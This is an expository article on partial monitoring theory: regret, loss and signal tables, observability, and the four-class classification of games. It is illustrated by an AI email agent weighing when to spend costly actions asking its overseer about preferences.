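# When an AI agent should spend actions purely on asking its overseer

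## The problem: an action that costs something and only teaches

Partial monitoring is the mathematical theory of repeated decisions in which the decision-maker does not see how well each decision turned out. It developed in game theory and machine learning. A typical example is a shop that sets prices and never learns what its customers would have paid. The theory also applies to an AI agent that cannot observe whether the person it works for is satisfied.

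Suppose an agent sorts one person's email. Hundreds of similar messages arrive each month, and the agent files each as spam or ordinary mail. The person rarely opens the spam folder and never comments on the sorting. If the agent is wrong about what the person considers spam, nothing in its daily work corrects it, and it repeats the mistake for as long as it runs. Its one remedy is to ask the person, who is its overseer, but every question takes up some of the person's attention and does not by itself sort any mail. If the agent asked about every message, the person would more or less be doing the sorting again.

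### Two tables

The theory divides time into *rounds*. In each round the agent takes one action and the world has one *outcome*, which for the email agent is whether this person would call the present message spam. For each action and outcome, one table gives the *loss*, a number between 0 and 1 for how bad the action is by the person's preferences, and a second table gives the *signal* the agent sees. The agent knows both tables and the total number of rounds n (the horizon) in advance, but it sees only the signals, not the outcomes or its own losses.

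Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, give a toy game of exactly this kind. The agent can file a message as spam, file it as not spam, or pay a cost c to learn the true label. These are the losses:

| Action | Message is not spam | Message is spam |
|---|---|---|
| File as spam | 1 | 0 |
| File as not spam | 0 | 1 |
| Ask for the true label | c | c |

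And these are the signals:

| Action | Message is not spam | Message is spam |
|---|---|---|
| File as spam | blank | blank |
| File as not spam | blank | blank |
| Ask for the true label | "not spam" | "spam" |

A wrong filing has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, but the agent sees the same blank either way. Asking, the bottom row of the signal table, is the only action whose entries differ between the two columns, so only asking gives the agent any information.

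Giving the agent both tables is a stronger assumption than it may look. The agent then already knows how bad a misfiled message is compared with an interruption, and it can trust the reply, so the only thing it doesn't know is the outcome. The basic theory also treats rounds as separate, so filing one message today does not change which messages arrive tomorrow.

### Regret

The obvious way to score the agent would be to add up its losses. But the mail may simply be hard to sort, and Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, point out that no useful guarantee on the total loss is possible. The theory therefore uses *regret*, the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action played in every round:

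regret = E[ L(A₁, x₁) + … + L(Aₙ, xₙ) ] − minₐ [ L(a, x₁) + … + L(a, xₙ) ]

Here L is the loss table, Aₜ is the agent's action in round t, and xₜ is the outcome of that round. E is the average over any randomness in the agent's choices. The minimum is over the available actions a, with all n outcomes known in hindsight.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 700 of them spam, and each question loses c = 0.1. Filing everything as spam loses 300, filing everything as ordinary mail loses 700, and asking about every message loses 100. Always asking is the best single action, so an agent that files everything as spam has a regret of 200. If c is 0.4 instead, always asking loses 400 and filing everything as spam becomes the best single action, so an agent that always asks has a regret of 100. An agent can therefore incur regret by asking too much as well as too little.

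A real email agent can read the message and would not treat a bank statement like a lottery offer, so the simple game is best pictured as running over one class of messages that look alike to the agent. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) extends the theory to agents that see a context before each decision, and compares their choices with the best action for each context.

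Most results in the field concern how regret grows with n. If it grows in proportion to n, the agent keeps losing the same average amount per round. If it grows more slowly, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the agent does about as well as the best single action. Game theorists call a strategy with this property Hannan-consistent.

A method's regret depends on the sequence of outcomes, so summarizing it in one number requires a way to handle the many possible sequences. *Minimax regret* uses the worst case. It is the smallest regret that any method can guarantee against an opponent who knows the method and picks the most damaging sequence before the first round. The worst case is useful even though nobody expects the person with the inbox to trick the agent, because the guarantee needs no assumption about where the messages come from. The drawback is that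 it is pessimistic. Part of the literature makes the milder assumption that outcomes are independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution.

*Bayesian regret* is instead the expected regret under a *prior*, the probabilities the agent initially assigns to the possible sequences of outcomes. After each signal, the agent updates these by Bayes' rule into a *posterior*. Suppose a shop's newsletter arrives n times, and the person either regards every issue as spam or wants every issue. The agent gives spam a probability of 0.8. If it files every issue as spam, it sees only blanks, its posterior stays at 0.8 however long it works, and its Bayesian regret is 0.2n. If it asks once, the posterior jumps to 0 or 1, every later filing is correct, and the regret is c. Asking once is therefore better whenever c is below 0.2n. That threshold is 0.2 for a single issue and 200 for 1,000 issues, which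 is far more than the loss from any one action in the table.

Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that, when the number of actions is finite, the minimax (worst-case) regret equals the Bayesian (average) regret of the best method under the least favourable prior. A bound on Bayesian regret that holds for every prior is therefore also a worst-case bound. The proof shows that a method with the worst-case guarantee exists, but does not construct it.

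### What the agent gets to see

The signal table distinguishes partial monitoring from better-known learning problems. Under *full information*, the signal is the outcome itself, so the agent can work out the loss from every action, including those it did not take. The email agent would have full information if the person went through all the mail each evening and moved every misfiled message to where it belonged.

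Under *bandit feedback*, the agent sees only the loss of the action it took. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.) For example, an agent that suggests one article each morning learns whether the person reads it, but not whether they would have read a different one. To learn about an alternative, the agent has to try it, which may lead to a worse result if the alternative is poor. But trying it is still an attempt at the task, and it may turn out well.

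*Partial monitoring* allows any signal table, with full information and bandit feedback as special cases. Bartók and colleagues and Kirschner and colleagues both use the example of dynamic pricing, in which a seller names a price and sees only whether the customer buys. After a sale, the seller's loss is the gap between the price and what the customer would have paid, but the seller never sees that gap. In a game called "cops and robbers", the agent sees the loss of every action except the one it took.

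In the spam game, the email agent doesn't learn by doing its work. It could file ten million messages and know no more about the person than it did at the start, whereas a bandit agent gets evidence about an action by taking it. Kirschner and colleagues, whose version of the theory uses linear features instead of tables, say their model differs from the corresponding bandit model only in that the feedback from an action need not match its reward.

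### Two kinds of question

In the spam game, the agent asks about the message in front of it, and the answer tells it where to file that message. Asking means a certain loss of c instead of a possible loss of 1. If a message is spam with probability p, filing it as spam has an expected loss of 1 − p, and filing it as ordinary mail has an expected loss of p. Asking therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is between c and 1 − c. At c = 0.1, even an agent that ignored future messages would ask whenever the chance of spam was between 10 and 90 per cent.

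Apple tasting, an old toy example in the field, is similar. A merchant can taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten. A tasted apple can't be sold, which costs a fixed amount, but the merchant at least avoids selling a rotten one.

Other questions only teach the agent something. Suppose the agent asks, "Do you generally want to hear from shops you have bought from?", and while it waits for the reply, a message that needed attention within the hour goes unsorted. The reply may improve hundreds of later decisions, but in the present round the agent has interrupted the person and left its work undone. A *pure query* is an action like this one, which reveals something about the person's preferences, costs something, and does no useful work in that round.

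A pure query of this sort is also a *dominated action*, meaning that it is never the best choice for its own round, whatever the truth is. ("The truth" here includes the mix of outcomes, such as the share of messages that are spam.) *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) builds this into its model. A question there always earns a reward of −1, while no working action has an expected reward below 0. If loss is one minus reward, a question has a loss of 2 and a working action has an expected loss of at most 1. So whatever the agent believes about the person, asking is worse than working in the current round, and its only value is in later rounds.

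That value can still be large. In the newsletter example, even if the agent loses a full unit by asking, as much as it would from the worst possible filing, asking one question is still the better plan when there are more than five issues to deal with.

A question that would settle the present case may still be dominated because c, the loss from asking, is too high. When c is above 1/2 in the spam game, one of the two ways of filing always has an expected loss of 1/2 or less, so asking never has the lowest expected loss, even though the answer would tell the agent where the message belongs. Timing also matters. If the mail can wait until the person replies, a general question about shops may settle the message in hand as well, and then it is no longer a pure query. If the mail cannot wait, even the answer to "Is this one spam?" comes too late to help with that message. So which kind a question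 is depends on what the agent could have done with the round and whether the answer arrives in time to be used in it, not on the wording alone.

### Two lines of research

Rustichini introduced the finite version of partial monitoring in 1999 and developed Hannan-consistent strategies for it. In 2001, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved that in any finite game played over n rounds, either every method can suffer regret proportional to n, or some method keeps regret to about n^(3/4). Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz (2007), in *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring*, describe the favourable case roughly as the one in which the payoffs, after suitable transformations, are a linear function of the expected signals. The spam game meets this condition because the share of each label among the replies determines the average loss of either way of filing. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2006),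 in *Regret minimization under partial monitoring*, lowered the guarantee to the order of n^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this reduces the bound on regret from about 32,000 to 10,000. They also showed that for some games no method can improve on this order. Their example was a variant of label-efficient prediction, in which a forecaster learns the outcome only by requesting it, so the loss incurred by asking was central to the theory early on. Later work, which Bartók and colleagues drew together and extended, sorted finite games into four classes by how fast their minimax regret must grow.

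Alignment researchers took up such questions for a different reason. They wanted agents to learn what people want from the people themselves, since writing it all down in advance is often impractical. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game between a human and a robot in which the robot does not know the reward it should pursue. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which began as a 2016 workshop paper, Krueger, Evans and colleagues studied an agent that does its work as usual and can give up a set amount of reward to see how well that piece of work went. They recognised the simplest form of this as partial monitoring, with every working action appearing twice in the tables, once with the feedback and the lost reward and once with neither. Both versions do the same work, and the feedback comes too late to change it, so the version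 with feedback always earns less in that round.

Jeon and Van Roy (2024) built their "bandit alignment problem" on the hidden-utility bandit of Freedman and colleagues (2023), which came out of work on choosing which human teacher to query. In Jeon and Van Roy's problem, the agent doesn't know how the world responds to its actions or what the person prefers, and it has to learn about both while still getting something done. They object to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning because it assumes a fully known environment. They also object to the common practice of collecting human feedback in one phase, without weighing its cost, and then deploying the system with no further questions. Their methods come from the bandit literature, but as in partial monitoring, the agent never observes its loss, and the signals it receives depend on its actions. A preference in their example can be any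 number between 0 and 1, whereas the spam game has only two outcomes, so theorems about finite tables do not carry over to their example unchanged.

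## How losses and feedback decide the achievable regret

In a game with finitely many actions and outcomes, the loss table and the signal table together determine how fast the minimax regret grows with n. There are only four possibilities: it is zero, or it grows like n^(1/2), n^(2/3) or n. The loss table determines which actions the agent may have to decide between. The signal table determines whether the agent can compare those actions and what it has to play to do so.

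### Cells and neighbours

The *cell* of an action is the set of outcome mixes at which no other action has a smaller average loss. In the spam game a mix is p, the share of messages that are spam, so the cells are intervals between 0 and 1. Asking is best for p between c and 1 − c, so at c = 0.1 its cell runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The cell of "file as not spam" lies below that range, and the cell of "file as spam" lies above it. If 95 per cent of the messages turn out to be spam, filing everything as spam was the best single action.

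With three outcomes, the possible mixes fill a triangle, and the cells are polygons inside it. In Lattimore and Szepesvári's example, the weather can bring sun, snow or rain, and a person can climb, ski, perform a rain dance, or stay in and do mathematics. Climbing is best near the constant-sun corner of the triangle, skiing near the snow corner and the rain dance near the rain corner. Mathematics has a middling loss in any weather, and its cell lies between the others.

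An action is *Pareto-optimal* if its cell has the full dimension of the space of mixes, which means some length on a line or some area in a triangle. A *degenerate* action has a thinner cell, such as a single point on the line, so it sometimes ties for best but never beats all the others. A *dominated* action has an empty cell. If asking has loss c, it is Pareto-optimal when c is below 1/2 and dominated when c is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2 it is degenerate, because its cell is the single point p = 1/2, where all three actions lose 1/2. These names follow *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018). Their 2019 paper counts dominated actions as degenerate too.

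Two Pareto-optimal actions are *neighbours* if their cells share a full boundary, which is a point on the line or an edge in the triangle. Cells that touch only at a corner of the triangle do not count. In the spam game at c = 0.1, asking is a neighbour of both ways of filing, but the two ways of filing are not neighbours because the cell of asking lies between theirs. From c = 1/2 upwards, the two filing cells meet at p = 1/2, so the two ways of filing become neighbours.

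Checking neighbours is enough because the other comparisons follow from them. In the weather game, the cells of skiing and the rain dance do not share an edge, but each shares one with the cell of mathematics. The loss difference between skiing and the rain dance is the difference between skiing and mathematics plus the difference between mathematics and the rain dance.

### Estimating a difference in loss

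To choose between two actions, an agent needs to know which has the smaller loss, but not how large either loss is. In one of Lattimore and Szepesvári's examples, there are two actions and four outcomes, and the signal shows only which action is better in the current round. The agent sees the same signal when the losses are 1 and 1/2 as when they are 1/2 and 0, so it can't tell how well it is doing, but it can still work out which action is better.

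So the test is whether the agent can put the loss difference together from signals. An *estimation function* f for two actions a and b assigns a number to every combination of an action and a signal, in such a way that

L(a, x) − L(b, x) = Σᵢ f(i, Φ(i, x)) for every outcome x.

Here L is the loss table, Φ is the signal table, and i runs over all the actions. The left side is the difference the agent cannot see, and the right side contains only signals. The same f must work for every outcome because the agent does not know which one it faces.

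The agent plays one action per round, so it sees only one term of the sum. It can correct for this by choosing its action at random and dividing the term it sees by that action's probability. Suppose the email agent asks with probability 1/100 in each round, and scores the reply "not spam" as 1, the reply "spam" as −1, and every blank as 0. After dividing by 1/100, it records 100 or −100 when it asks and 0 when it does not. If the message is spam, the average record is 1/100 × (−100) = −1, which is the loss of filing it as spam minus the loss of filing it as ordinary mail. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, and the less often the agent asks, the more rounds it needs to average out the noise.

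A game is *globally observable* if an estimation function exists for every pair of neighbours. The function may use the signals of any action, even one with a high loss.

A game is *locally observable* if, for every pair of neighbours a and b, some estimation function is zero except on a, b and any actions that are equally good wherever a and b tie. (Each extra action's row in the loss table is a weighted average of the rows of a and b, or a copy of one of them.) When the choice between a and b is close, all of these actions are nearly as good as the best one, so the agent loses little by playing them to learn more. In a game that is only globally observable, the agent may have to play an action it already knows is clearly worse.

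### The four classes

The classification theorem uses nothing beyond these definitions:

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | Spam game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No two actions are neighbours | 0 | c = 0 |
| Easy | There are neighbours, and the game is locally observable | Order n^(1/2) | c above 0 and up to 1/2 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | Order n^(2/3) | c above 1/2 |
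| Hopeless | Not globally observable | Proportional to n | Replies that never vary, c above 0 |

At c = 0 asking is free, so the agent can ask about every message and have zero regret. Asking is optimal on the whole line, which is therefore its cell. The two ways of filing are optimal only at the end points, and no two actions are neighbours.

For c between 0 and 1/2, asking is a neighbour of both "file as not spam" and "file as spam". The loss of "file as not spam" minus the loss of asking is −c if the message is not spam and 1 − c if it is, so one estimation function is f(ask, "not spam") = −c and f(ask, "spam") = 1 − c, with zero everywhere else. For the loss of asking minus the loss of "file as spam", the function is f(ask, "not spam") = c − 1 and f(ask, "spam") = c, again with zero everywhere else. Both functions use only the replies to questions, and asking belongs to both pairs, so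 the game is locally observable and easy.

When c is above 1/2, the only neighbours are the two ways of filing. The loss of "file as spam" minus the loss of "file as not spam" is 1 for ordinary mail and −1 for spam. Setting f(ask, "not spam") = 1 and f(ask, "spam") = −1 reproduces this difference, so the game is globally observable. A local estimation function could use only the signals from filing, because asking loses more than either way of filing at p = 1/2, where the two tie. Those signals are always blank, so any function of them adds up to the same number for both outcomes and cannot reproduce the difference. The game is therefore not locally observable, which makes it hard.

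At exactly c = 1/2, asking is as good as either way of filing when p = 1/2, so the same function with values 1 and −1 is allowed and the game is still easy. An action that is never uniquely the best can therefore determine a game's class through its signals alone.

The game becomes hopeless if the losses stay the same but the person replies "looks fine" to every question. The signals are then the same for both outcomes, so no estimation function exists. The agent therefore behaves identically in a run of n messages that are all spam and a run of n that are all ordinary mail. Each message it files is wrong in one of the two runs, and each question loses c in both, so its total loss over the two runs is at least n or 2cn, whichever is smaller. In at least one run, its regret is at least n/2 or cn, whichever is smaller. A less demanding measure of regret for such games compares the agent with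 what is achievable given the signals, but using it does not help the agent learn what the person wants.

Unlike the spam game, some games are hard even when asking is Pareto-optimal, meaning that it is sometimes the best action. Suppose the agent has three folders, loses 1 for using the wrong one, and loses c = 0.6 by asking. If each folder is right a third of the time, the best guess loses 2/3 on average, so asking is better. But if two folders are each right half the time, guessing between them loses only 0.5. The game is hard because these two folders are neighbours, using either gives no feedback, and asking loses more than either where they tie.

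A pure query is dominated, so it is always worse than two neighbouring actions where they tie, and a local estimation function can never use it. If the agent needs pure queries to tell some pair of neighbours apart, the theorem implies that its worst-case regret is at least of order n^(2/3). The agent can't reduce this to order n^(1/2) by timing its questions better. It would need another source of information, such as feedback that comes with the work itself.

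### Where the exponents come from

The exponents 1/2 and 2/3 follow from a short calculation. It is a heuristic, it ignores constant factors, and it is not a proof.

Suppose two neighbouring actions differ by Δ in average loss and the agent does not know which is better. Signals are noisy because individual messages vary, so the agent needs about 1/Δ² informative signals to find out. For the same reason, a pollster needs on the order of 10,000 interviews to detect a lead of one percentage point. If the agent decides not to find out, it loses at most Δ per round, or Δn over n rounds.

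In a hard game, each informative signal adds about c to the regret. Learning which action is better takes about 1/Δ² signals, where Δ is the gap between the actions' average losses, so it adds about c/Δ² in total. Not learning adds up to about Δn over n rounds. An agent that chooses the option with less regret therefore has a regret of about min(c/Δ², Δn). This is largest when the two terms are equal, at Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), where the regret is about c^(1/3) n^(2/3).

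In an easy game, the informative action is one of the two contenders or ties with them, so each play of it adds at most about Δ to the regret. Finding out which contender is better takes about 1/Δ² plays, which add about 1/Δ² × Δ = 1/Δ to the regret. The total regret is about min(1/Δ, Δn), which is largest at Δ = n^(−1/2), where it equals n^(1/2).

For a million rounds and c = 1, the numbers are as follows:

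| Gap Δ | Not finding out (Δn) | Finding out in a hard game (c/Δ²) | Finding out in an easy game (1/Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The worst-case regret is 10,000 in the hard game, at a gap of 0.01, and 1,000 in the easy game, at a gap of 0.001. Large gaps do little harm in either game because a few questions reveal them. In the hard game, a gap of 0.001 is not worth investigating, because the agent would have to ask in every round to save 0.001 per round. A good agent therefore never resolves some small uncertainties about the person.

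The calculation also shows that regret changes gradually as c crosses 1/2. In the spam game, a question adds about c − 1/2 to the regret, since even the better way of filing loses nearly 1/2. At c = 0.501 that is about 0.001 per question, and the worst-case regret over a million rounds is about 0.001^(1/3) × 10,000 = 1,000, the same as for an easy game. The game is now in a harder class, but its regret becomes noticeably higher only at much longer horizons.

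Lattimore and Szepesvári's proof that regret in hard games must grow at least as fast as n^(2/3) relies on the same balance. They take two neighbouring actions that fail the local test and start from a mix on the boundary between them. Shifting the mix slightly to either side gives two possible worlds, and in each a different one of the two actions is better by Δ. Because the pair fails the local test, the direction of the shift can be chosen so that the signals of the two actions, and of any that tie with them, have the same distribution in both worlds. Only other actions can reveal which world it is, and each of those loses a fixed amount more than the best action.

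Every method loses at least an amount of order n^(2/3) in some world. If it plays the revealing actions more than n^(2/3) times on average, those plays alone lose that much. If it plays them less often, we can choose Δ of order n^(−1/3). Each revealing signal then provides evidence of order Δ², or n^(−2/3), so the total evidence from at most n^(2/3) signals stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. The method therefore has a fixed chance of mostly playing the wrong action in one of the worlds, which loses about Δn = n^(2/3).

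### Who proved what

Researchers proved the theorem in stages over almost two decades. Trivial games need hardly any proof, because one action is best at every mix and the agent can play it. The n^(2/3) guarantee of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues covers every globally observable game. Antos and colleagues showed in 2013 that regret in an easy game must grow at least like n^(1/2). Bartók and colleagues proved the n^(2/3) lower bound for hard games. They also set out the four classes, but only for games without degenerate actions.

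The classification still lacked a method that achieves about n^(1/2) regret in every easy game. Foster and Rakhlin had proposed one in 2012, called NeighborhoodWatch, but it explored degenerate actions at a fixed low rate, which is too little when the agent depends on their signals. In 2018 Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification with a version that plays a degenerate action in proportion to the two neighbours it helps to compare. They also found that the earlier analyses had wrongly swapped an average and a maximum, and they corrected a small error in the lower bound for hard games. Their guarantee still had a logarithmic factor on top of n^(1/2), which they removed in 2019, so the upper and lower bounds for easy games now match in their dependence on n.

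### How well the signals line up with the losses

A finite table needs a column for each possible combination of the person's preferences, so 20 separate yes-or-no preferences require more than a million columns. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2020) avoids this by describing the unknown preferences as a list θ of d numbers, for instance how much the person minds cost, delay and noise. Each action a has a known list of features φₐ, and its average loss is the inner product ⟨φₐ, θ⟩, which multiplies each feature by the matching number in θ and adds the results. (The paper uses rewards, which are losses with the sign reversed.) The signal from action a is Mₐθ plus random error, where Mₐ is a known matrix.

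Global observability now means that the agent can write the loss difference of any two candidate actions as a weighted sum of average signals, just as with f. The linear form also makes it possible to measure how well the signals do this job. The *alignment constant* is

α = max over v, a, b of [ min over i of ⟨φₐ − φ_b, v⟩² / ‖Mᵢ v‖² ].

Here v is a direction in which two possible truths might differ. The numerator measures how much that difference matters for the choice between a and b, and the denominator measures how strongly it shows in the signal of action i. The minimum is reached at the most revealing action, and the maximum at the worst combination of direction and choice. If some difference between truths matters for a choice but shows in no action's signal, α is infinite.

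Suppose an agent must book one of two hotels, whose average losses for this traveller are θ₁ and θ₂. Booking gives the agent no feedback. Asking the traveller a question is always worse than either booking, and the reply is s(θ₁ − θ₂) plus noise of a fixed size, where s is how clearly the traveller answers. In this game α = 1/s², so α rises from 1 to 100 when s falls from 1 to 0.1, and the agent needs 100 times as many questions to reach the same precision. At s = 0, α is infinite and the game is hopeless.

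Kirschner and colleagues proved that regret of order α^(1/3) n^(2/3) is achievable in globally observable games, up to logarithmic factors. In the hotel example, the vague traveller multiplies α by 100 but the bound by only 100^(1/3), or about 4.6. The heuristic gives the same answer, because resolving each gap now takes α/Δ² questions. The increase is modest because the agent responds to the vagueness partly by leaving more small gaps unresolved.

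For easy games, Kirschner and colleagues (2023) use a local version of the constant, computed by comparing only the actions that might still be the best and using only the signals those actions reveal. They bound the regret by about the square root of αn, again up to logarithmic factors, where α is the local constant averaged over the rounds. Under bandit feedback the local constant is at most 4. They reach the right exponent in every class with a single method, information-directed sampling, described below.

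In this linear work, θ stays fixed and only the noise varies. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, let an opponent choose a new θ in every round, as in the worst-case version of the spam game. With finitely many actions, they again obtain n^(1/2) regret for easy games and n^(2/3) for hard ones. They also restate the local condition more intuitively. A game is easy if, for any θ and any candidate action, the agent can work out how much worse that action is than the best one using only signals from actions that do at least as well as the candidate.

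Their bounds depend on the size of the weights that turn signals into loss differences. In one of their examples, each signal is a blend of the action's own loss, with weight ε, and the average loss of all the actions, with weight 1 − ε. An overseer who reports a general mood that barely reflects the particular choice would be similar. The difference between two signals is ε times the difference between the two losses, so the agent can recover the loss difference by dividing by ε, and the game is easy for every ε above zero. But the bound on regret grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, it is about 100 times what it would be if each action revealed its own loss. Leaving other constants aside, 100 × n^(1/2) is larger than n^(2/3) until n passes a trillion, so knowing that such a game is easy is of little use over any realistic number of rounds.

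### What the class leaves open

The finite theorem has the same problem, since it gives the exponent of n but not the constant in front. For easy games with k actions, d outcomes and no degenerate, dominated or duplicate actions, Lattimore and Szepesvári proved a regret bound of k^(3/2) (d + 1) √(8n log k). For the spam game with c below 1/2, that comes to about 46,000 over a million rounds. Their bound for globally observable games, applied to the spam game with c above 1/2, comes to about 51,000. The actual regret may be far smaller than these upper bounds, but over a million rounds the bounds for the two classes are close. Over a billion rounds, they are about 1.5 million and 5.1 million.

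The constants can get much worse. In hard games, and in easy games with degenerate actions, the bound depends on the largest value the estimation functions must take. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a general limit of d^(1/2) (1 + k)^(d/2) for this value, where k is the number of actions and d is the number of outcomes. For 10 actions and 20 outcomes, the limit is more than 100 billion. The value will be far smaller in many games, but they believe that exponential growth with the number of outcomes is unavoidable in general. They also say that researchers understand how regret should depend on the details of the tables only in special cases.

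The classes also describe the worst case over all mixes of outcomes. A hard game may contain ranges of these mixes where the agent could do as well as in an easy game, for example because the two actions that are difficult to compare are both far from the best. Both of their papers list as an open problem how to exploit this against a broad range of opponents.

The division into four also doesn't extend to all infinite games. When there are finitely many actions but infinitely many outcomes, every exponent from 1/2 to 1 occurs in some game, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Di Gennaro and colleagues credit this result to Lattimore. This range of exponents doesn't arise in the linear games above because their losses and signals have such a regular form. When there are infinitely many actions, such as every possible price or every possible wording of a message, the rate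 also depends on the geometry of the action set, including how curved it is. Kirschner and colleagues describe a full classification of such games as an open question.

Finally, the class depends on which truths θ the agent considers possible. Kirschner and colleagues give an example with two actions and no informative signals, in which the first action is better by 1 under either outcome. If θ has to be a mix of the two outcomes, the first action is always best and the game is trivial. If θ can be any list of two numbers up to a certain size, including negative ones, the second action may be better, and the game is hopeless because the agent has no way to find out. Because the features and signals are the same in both versions, the 2020 classification of linear games did not imply the one for finite games, or the other way round. The 2023 classification lets the user state constraints on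 θ and covers both kinds of game, for outcomes drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

Knowledge about the person can have the same effect. At c = 0.7 the spam game is hard. But if the agent knows that at least 60 per cent of messages in this class are spam in the long run, filing them all as spam is always the best action, and it has nothing to ask. In the newsletter example, a single question is enough because the agent knows that the person wants either every issue or none. Such knowledge helps only if it is correct. An agent that relies on the 60 per cent figure when the true share is 30 per cent files everything as spam, sees only blanks, and has a regret of 0.4 per message for as long as it runs.

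## Which forms of oversight are easy and which are hard

An overseer can answer questions, react to finished work, choose between two drafts or mark the top few items on a list. Each arrangement has its own loss table and signal table, so the same person can be easy to learn from in one arrangement and hard in another.

### Questions that settle the present case

The spam game, in which the reply gives the correct folder for the current message, is easy as long as a question loses at most 1/2, however many folders there are. If two folders tie for best, each is right at most half the time, so guessing either one loses at least 1/2 on average. A question that loses less than 1/2 is better than both, so no two folders are ever neighbours. The agent only has to compare folders with asking, and the replies contain all the information it needs for that.

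An easy game can still involve a huge number of questions, because the best single action may be to ask every time. Suppose a million messages arrive, 70 per cent of them spam, and asking about a message loses 0.1 while misfiling it loses 1. Filing a message without asking then loses at least 0.2 more than asking, on average. An agent with a regret of 1,000 can therefore file at most 5,000 messages without asking, so it asks about at least 995,000. If 95 per cent of the messages are spam, the best action is to file them all as spam, and the same regret allows at most 20,000 questions.

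Under the theory, the 995,000 questions are a success because, with a question penalty of 0.1, the person is better off answering them. If so many questions would make the person furious, the penalty in the table is too low. Raising it above 1/2 reduces the number of questions but makes the game hard.

### Pure queries and silent work

Suppose the reply comes too late to help with the present message, or is too general to settle it, so that asking is a pure query. Suppose also that the work is silent, meaning that the signal from each working action is the same whatever the outcome. If at least two working actions are neighbours, the game is not locally observable. It is therefore hard if the replies are good enough to estimate the loss differences, and hopeless otherwise.

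The proof uses only the definitions of cells, neighbours and estimation functions.

1. Take any two neighbours a and b. Neighbours are Pareto-optimal, and a pure query is dominated, so both a and b are working actions.
2. A local estimation function for a and b may use an action i only if i is also best wherever a and b tie. In terms of cells, the cell of i must contain the boundary between the cells of a and b. That boundary is not empty, but the cell of a pure query is, so the function can use only working actions.
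3. Suppose such a function f exists. Each working action i always gives the same signal sᵢ, so L(a, x) − L(b, x) = Σᵢ f(i, sᵢ) for every outcome x. The right side does not contain x, so the loss difference is the same number K for every outcome.
4. At a mix where a and b tie, the average loss difference is zero. The average of a constant is the constant itself, so K = 0. Then a and b have equal losses for every outcome and are copies of each other. Copies have the same cell, whereas the cells of neighbours meet only along a boundary, so f cannot exist.

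The proof doesn't depend on how much a pure query loses, so the game stays hard as long as the query is dominated. A smaller loss does reduce the regret, which by the earlier heuristic is about c^(1/3) n^(2/3), where c is now how much more a query loses than working does.

The same proof covers the agent of Krueger and colleagues, which can give up some reward to get a report on the work it has just done. Work without a report is silent because the agent gets no feedback, and work with a report is dominated because the same work without one earns more. Kirschner and colleagues give two industrial examples with a similar structure. Inspecting a product can destroy it, and some instruments for tuning a particle accelerator provide a lot of information but spoil every measurement further down the beam.

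Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that the spam game is hopeless without the questions, meaning that regret grows in proportion to n. Allowing the questions can reduce regret to order n^(2/3), even though asking is a dominated action.

One condition in the proof that matters in practice is that neither of the two neighbouring actions gives any feedback. In Lattimore and Szepesvári's weather game, a person who stays in to do mathematics learns nothing about the weather, but the game is still easy because every pair of neighbours includes an outdoor activity, which reveals the weather. An assistant that hears nothing when it leaves a document unchanged is in a similar position if every edit it might make instead draws a comment.

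The other condition is a finite list of actions. Some work can be adjusted by degrees, and near the best setting the loss from a small error is often only about the square of the error. Kirschner and colleagues proved that regret of order n^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors, is achievable in every globally observable game whose set of actions is smooth and curved everywhere, such as a ball. A rough calculation shows why. After q questions, the error in the agent's estimate is about q^(−1/2), so each later round loses about 1/q. If each question loses c, the total loss over n rounds is about cq + n/q, which has a minimum of 2(cn)^(1/2). With c = 1 and a million rounds, that is 2,000, compared with 10,000 for a choice between two fixed alternatives.

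### Work that draws reactions

If the person's response to each piece of work depends on its quality, the agent can compare two actions by trying each for a while. The estimation function needs only the signals from those two actions, so the game is easy.

However, many reactions depend only weakly on how good the action was. Someone may reply a little more warmly to a good summary than to a bad one, but most of the variation in their tone comes from how their day is going. Let ε be the strength of the reactions, so that if two actions differ by Δ in average loss, the average reactions to them differ by εΔ, with noise of a fixed size. The following estimate is an unpublished heuristic, derived here in the same way as the earlier one for the exponents.

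The agent needs about 1/(εΔ)² rounds to detect a difference of εΔ. Each round adds at most about Δ to the regret, so finding out which action is better adds about 1/(ε²Δ). If the agent never finds out, it adds about Δn over all n rounds. These two amounts are equal at Δ = 1/(εn^(1/2)), where the regret is n^(1/2)/ε. Di Gennaro and colleagues' bound for blended signals also grows like 1/ε.

If the agent can instead ask questions that get clear answers, and each question adds about 1 to its regret, its total regret is about n^(2/3). Asking is therefore better when ε is below about n^(−1/6), which is about 0.3 for a thousand rounds and 0.1 for a million. At ε = 0.02 over a million rounds, regret is about 50,000 if the agent relies on reactions and about 10,000 if it asks. The game is still easy under the classification because the agent gets reactions without asking, but it should ask anyway.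 The threshold is higher when each question adds less regret. If each adds 1/8, the threshold is 0.2 for a million rounds.

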